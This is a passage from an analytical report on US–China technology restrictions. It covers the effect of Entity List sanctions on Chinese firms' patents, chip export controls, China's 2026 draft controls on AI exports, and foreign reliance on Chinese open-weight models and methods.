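If Chinese inventors cite an American patent 60% as readily as a Chinese one, and American inventors cite a Chinese patent 20% as readily as an American one, integration is the average of the two rates, 0.4, and China's dependence is the difference, also 0.4. By these measures, the two countries became steadily more integrated between 2000 and 2021, while China's dependence peaked around 2009 and then declined. Chinese firms in less integrated fields filed more patents but were less profitable and productive, which Han and colleagues attribute to repeating work others had already done.

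They then compared firms before and after the United States put companies in their field on the Entity List. Chinese firms in the affected fields did worse, and so did firms downstream, in fields whose patents build on the affected ones. Firms upstream, whose technology the affected fields build on, became more productive and made more high-quality inventions. In the published version, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) also report that the affected fields became more integrated with American technology after the sanctions. Listing Chinese companies evidently did not stop inventors in those fields from using American patents, which anyone can read.

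Han and colleagues compared whole fields, so their results combine listed and unlisted companies in the same fields. Cao and colleagues looked at the listed companies themselves. They matched the Entity List with patent records for about 28,000 Chinese firms and found 182 listed ones. Their main estimate compares firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had previously patented at similar rates.

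After listing, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. The loss is 14.0% when patents are weighted by citations from later patents. The decline in high-technology patents became clear two years after listing. Firms that already had many patents lost less, which fits the idea that capable groups depend less on what others withhold.

#### Studies that find the opposite

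Another comparison suggests that the list made Chinese firms more inventive. Using data from 2017 to 2022, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) found in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* that companies on the Chinese stock market filed more patents and spent more on research after the United States put them on the list. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that being put on the list raised firms' research spending relative to their size by about 17% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies, but had little or even a negative effect on what they invented.

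State support could explain much of the disagreement. Publicly traded companies are large and well connected, and subsidies often reward firms for filing patents, so a firm that receives more money may file more patents without making better inventions. Cao and colleagues' estimates deserve more weight because they account for patent quality and compare firms with similar patent histories, although they depend on fewer than 182 blacklisted firms. The evidence tentatively suggests that blacklisting made firms spend more for each useful invention.

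### Lost contact or lost goods?

A listed company loses American supplies, and its American colleagues may also stop working with it. Cao and colleagues could partly separate these two effects, because only some of the firms had invented things with Americans before:

effect of lost contact = (change at listed firms with earlier US collaborators) − (change at listed firms without them)

Each change is relative to similar unlisted firms. The decline in patents came entirely from listed firms that had worked with American inventors. Listed firms without American collaborators did not lose patents, and by some measures they filed more, which suggests that missing chips and software did not cause the whole decline. After listing, firms had fewer American inventors per patent and somewhat fewer European ones, but more from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

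A revised version, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), says lost collaboration was the primary cause of the decline. This wording is safer because firms with American colleagues may also have bought more American equipment or designed their products around it. Huawei lost both kinds of support when its chip-design company could no longer have advanced chips made abroad. For companies like Huawei, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of losing goods from the effect of losing contact.

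Still, this result agrees with the evidence in section 9 that losing a co-author does more harm than reading less foreign work.

### What the chip controls changed

These findings may not apply to AI laboratories after 2022. The data in the studies by Han and colleagues and Cao and colleagues end in 2021, before the chip controls began, and a company can file a patent without the thousands of processors needed to train a leading AI model.

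Under the rough model in section 8, halving a Chinese laboratory's compute would put it 12 × log₁₀(2), or about 3.6 months, further behind. Getting every new American method four months late would put it 2 months further behind. Hardware could therefore matter more than contact for the largest models, although contact mattered more for the patents of listed firms.

The number of Chinese AI papers kept growing under the controls (section 2), but this is weak evidence about frontier research, because most AI papers need only modest compute. There is better reason to think that a shortage of compute changed what Chinese researchers worked on. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm may be an example (section 8), but laboratories everywhere want to save compute, so one algorithm is not enough to conclude that the controls made Chinese research more efficient.

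A stronger test would compare topics that need a lot of compute, such as training large language models, with topics that need little, such as learning theory. If the controls changed the direction of research, Chinese groups should have moved away from compute-heavy topics after October 2022, relative to groups in countries that could still buy the chips. Researchers would also need to know who had stockpiled, rented or smuggled chips, since many groups lost access later than the official date.

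#### Chips that both governments restrict

Nvidia's H200 chip shows how hard it is to attribute a shortage to one government. President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and the United States began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. But Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. China had its own restrictions, and Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

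Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but did not say why or for how long (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

The United States then further restricted Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. Under the rule of 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

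The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek used 512 chips for the reinforcement learning that produced R1 (section 7). A data centre that rented only 512 H200s to Chinese companies would stay below the threshold, so the rule would still allow some important experiments, though it would restrict the training of a large new base model much more.

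### Did the controls make China self-reliant?

Critics argue that controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Han and colleagues found gains upstream, which supports this argument, and James reports that domestic chips have taken over much of the Chinese market. If American suppliers leave the market, Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the revenue funds their next designs.

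Chinese AI laboratories are the buyers in that transaction. They have to pay for the substitutes, rewrite software for them and wait while the chipmakers improve. In Han and colleagues' terms, chipmakers are upstream and laboratories are downstream, where firms did worse. The comparison is loose because Han and colleagues traced citations between patents rather than sales of chips, but it explains how controls could help Chinese chipmakers while slowing Chinese AI research.

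Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that compute is still scarce. They spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on an older generation of American chips, despite political pressure to buy Chinese ones, and Moonshot expects to release major models less often if it loses its overseas compute (section 8). Beijing's import limits also complicate the critics' case, because the Chinese government was protecting domestic chipmakers from chips the United States was willing to sell. American controls probably gave it a stronger reason to do so, but it had sought self-sufficiency in semiconductors long before 2022.

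Export controls probably slow Chinese laboratories over a year or two by leaving them short of compute. But they may matter much less over a decade if Chinese chipmakers use the protected market to catch up.

### What American firms lost

Cao and colleagues found no general fall in patenting among American firms in fields where the United States had blacklisted Chinese companies, but American firms that had previously co-invented with Chinese partners filed significantly fewer patents. As in section 9, the loss at home fell mainly on those who had foreign collaborators.

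*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that innovation and financial results also worsened among the 160 American suppliers of blacklisted companies it covers. Han and colleagues found that American firms in general were little affected by how integrated their field was with China. The two findings are compatible, because a serious loss for 160 suppliers can be too small to show in an average over all publicly traded American companies.

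*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes how the harm from export controls could spread to chip research. Chipmakers pay for research out of revenue, so losing Chinese customers leaves them less to spend on the next generation of chips. The report models an extreme case, in which American chipmakers lose the entire Chinese market. The argument is also weaker while other customers are waiting for the same chips, because a processor that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to a data centre in Texas instead.

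### European limits on Chinese partners

If European researchers keep working with Chinese colleagues whom Americans avoid, they can pass on some of the know-how that American rules were meant to protect. European governments have restricted such collaboration less than the United States has. Since its 2023–24 round, the European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, has excluded organisations based in China from its innovation actions, the projects closest to a marketable product, but it left more of its earlier-stage research open to them. In May 2024 the EU's member states also recommended that universities assess the risks of foreign partnerships, but the recommendation is not binding and does not single out China.

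Britain requires Chinese students and researchers to get clearance under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can work in certain sensitive fields at its universities. The scheme resembles the American rule on foreign nationals, but officials check the person before arrival, and the requirement depends on the subject rather than on whether a particular piece of knowledge is controlled.

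The studies of American measures suggest that Europe's choices matter, because Chinese scientists who lost American partners often turned to third countries. But in Cao and colleagues' study, firms on the American list also worked somewhat less with European inventors. European companies that use American components can break American law by supplying a listed firm, so some may have avoided joint projects without their own governments telling them to.

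## China's plans to restrict its own AI technology

Most of the restrictions described so far were American, but in 2026 the Chinese government began planning its own limits on the AI technology that leaves the country. Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of many of their best models and often publish how they built them, so these limits would deprive foreigners of more than papers. The leading American companies keep their best weights private and publish little about training (section 8).

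### From private talks to a public draft

Chinese officials, led by the Commerce Ministry, began meeting privately with AI companies in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Reuters reported the talks in early July. The ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

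At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some commentators took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also asked them to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Heads of Chinese laboratories said at the time of the conference that the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Ten days after the speech, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.

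On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, according to the official announcement in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

### What the draft covers

The draft bans the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and requires a licence for the other 26. The bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They also cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities needs a licence, as do some chip designs.

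The draft's tests for large models include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, and ranking in the world's top ten in assessments that the draft doesn't name, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The American rule on model weights, which was never enforced, used the same 10²⁶ threshold (section 10). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

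DeepSeek's R1 would have passed well below both numerical thresholds. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the compute:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, one thirtieth of the threshold. R1 might still have needed a licence because of its ranking, so the unnamed assessments could matter more than the numbers.

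| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners using a model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) | Outside the controls |
| AI technology already public through papers or open-source releases | Outside the controls |
| New open-source releases of AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
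| Other installation of a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence required |
| Exporting the banned technologies | Not allowed |

An automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it files, according to the ministry's explanation reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). So the draft would not stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models, but it would give the government a record of each release and a procedure it could later tighten.

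The announcement exempts methods that are already public, but doesn't say whether researchers need a licence before first publishing a restricted method in a paper. The American rules cover that case by exempting fundamental research that scientists intend to publish (section 1). Neither the announcement nor the ministry's explanation mentions employees, so it's unclear whether the draft would stop people from taking tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs.

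The draft could also affect where Chinese companies train their models. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories want to know whether the rules apply when they train or run models on foreign-owned servers abroad. The United States restricted their access to chips in such data centres in November (section 10), so both governments may limit the same activity.

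Some countries would get easier terms than others. The ministry promised more help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China launched in July for sharing technology. None of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but its registration requirement applied from the start. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account linked to state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

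### How much others rely on Chinese weights

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. These figures show wide interest but overstate how much other countries depend on Chinese models, because one developer can download the same model many times, some derivatives are little more than compressed copies, and many users are in China.

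In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that large and small American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they have a reason to emphasise how widely companies use them. A few well-known examples also don't show how common the practice is.

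They also warn that removing the models later would take years, but the need to remove them would result from an American ban rather than a Chinese one. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them. A company that has downloaded Qwen can therefore keep using it whatever Beijing decides, and would miss only later versions.

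The download figures don't show how many academic projects in the United States or Europe start from Chinese weights. Researchers could find out by sampling conference papers and recording which model each experiment began with. Individual projects do show why a university would choose Chinese weights. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford built a reasoning model called s1 from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which the team could not have afforded to train itself. Fine-tuning it on only 1,000 worked problems took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

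Another Stanford experiment from 2025 gives some idea of what switching to American weights would involve. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on a number puzzle. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%, but Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples of checking and backtracking. The American model was therefore a workable substitute on that task after extra training. The comparison is old and covers only small models, so it is weak evidence about replacing a model as large as Kimi K3.

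### DeepSeek's methods in Western models

Foreign developers also use methods that Chinese laboratories have published. Two of DeepSeek's have spread to named Western models.

GRPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1 (section 7). The French company Mistral used a modified version to train its first reasoning model, Magistral, released in June 2025, five months after R1. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 27% to 74% without any training on another model's reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle also based the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 on GRPO.

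Withholding the GRPO algorithm alone would probably have delayed researchers in other countries very little. In February 2024, the same month DeepSeek published GRPO, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere published work on a very similar method called RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. Dutch researchers had described the basic idea of RLOO in 2019. DeepSeek's R1 paper was harder to replace because it showed that this kind of training could produce strong reasoning in a large model and described how to do it.

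The other method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory when a model is running. To generate each new token, a model uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, which it stores to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, these lists can fill much of a chip's memory. MLA instead stores one compressed list for each token and computes the keys and values from it when needed.

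DeepSeek's V3 model has 128 attention heads, which are parts of a layer that each look back in their own way, and each head uses 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value. The storage per token in each layer would be:

- standard attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers
- grouped attention, with 8 sets of keys and values shared among the heads: 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers
- MLA: 512 compressed numbers + 64 for the token's position = 576 numbers

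V3 has 61 layers. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would take up about 400 gigabytes of memory with standard attention, 25 with grouped attention and 7 with MLA.

Mistral adopted MLA, along with much of the rest of V3's design, in Mistral Large 3, which it released with open weights in December 2025. Researchers at the American chipmaker AMD published X-EcoMLA, a method for converting existing models to MLA. If DeepSeek had kept MLA secret, these groups could still have used grouped attention, which Google researchers published in 2023. They would have needed about three and a half times as much memory for the attention cache until somebody found a better method. This would have hindered groups with few chips, but it would not have stopped anyone from building a model.

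### Will the strongest models stay open?

Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. Webster had argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against security. The two views are compatible because Webster was describing the government's position at the time, while Fedasiuk was predicting a later outcome.

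Webster writes that China had allowed open releases because they brought Chinese companies users, investors and talent, and undercut the expensive models of American rivals. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds, since they already watch the domestic internet closely and a top model needs costly hardware. A model that could help people break into Chinese systems or make a pathogen might change their minds, but they could respond by requiring safeguards or the removal of dangerous training data instead of banning open weights.

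He also suggests that trailing the Americans by about six months reassures Beijing. If powerful models cause unexpected harm, American companies will probably encounter it first, and Chinese officials can then block the next release. That reassurance would weaken if Chinese models caught up.

The October draft fits Webster's account better than the view that closure is imminent. It restricts or bans certain hacking tools, in line with his expectation that security concerns would matter, but makes open release nearly automatic. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply, not that it is doing so. However, Fedasiuk's forecast concerns future models, and officials could make it come true under the draft by ending the automatic licence for the most capable ones.

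Companies may also close their models without being ordered to. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* predicts that they will do so for business reasons and that the state probably won't pay the billions needed to keep open models going. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, but then released the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max and asked outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Communist Party gains too much politically from open source to abandon it, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

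These are all expectations about decisions that officials and companies have not yet made. The next few flagship models will be better evidence. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. If that interval grows to months, or if companies release the weights of only smaller versions, access to the most advanced models is narrowing, even if the catalogue still favours open source.

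### Who would be slowed

If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models, universities and start-ups would probably lose the most. They can seldom train a large model themselves, and many need weights they can inspect and modify, which a paid service doesn't provide.

The length of their delay would depend on the best open models from other countries. In May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months (section 8). Suppose the best non-Chinese open models trail by 12 months (an invented figure). If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights tomorrow, users would have nothing better than the last Chinese model for eight months, until the other open models caught up with it. From then on, they would get each level of capability eight months later than if China had stayed open. The delay would shrink if American companies or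 Mistral released better open models.

Leading American laboratories would probably lose much less, because they have stronger models and far more compute (section 8). DeepSeek put its own models three to six months behind the frontier, according to Fortune (2026). The American lead is well documented, but the small loss is only inferred from it. American laboratories don't describe their training, so outsiders don't know how much they borrow from Chinese papers. A company that spends billions on compute could save a great deal by adopting even one efficient method from a weaker rival.

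In Europe, Mistral can build large models, but it used DeepSeek's published work for both its reasoning training and the design of its largest open model. European companies could rent American models instead of using Chinese ones, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from two of its models for more than two weeks (section 1). A company that has downloaded a model's weights doesn't face that risk. If China closed its best models, Europeans would depend more on American ones, unless Mistral or another European developer could replace the Chinese models.

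Restrictions would hurt China too. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, expects them to backfire because a model with more users gets more feedback and more software built around it, but he doesn't estimate how much this matters. There is firmer evidence that Chinese laboratories learn from one another's open releases. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2, an earlier model, largely on DeepSeek's V3, including MLA. Publicly posted weights can't be limited to Chinese developers, so a ban on open release would also deprive DeepSeek's Chinese rivals of such designs, unless Beijing arranged for the companies to share them privately.
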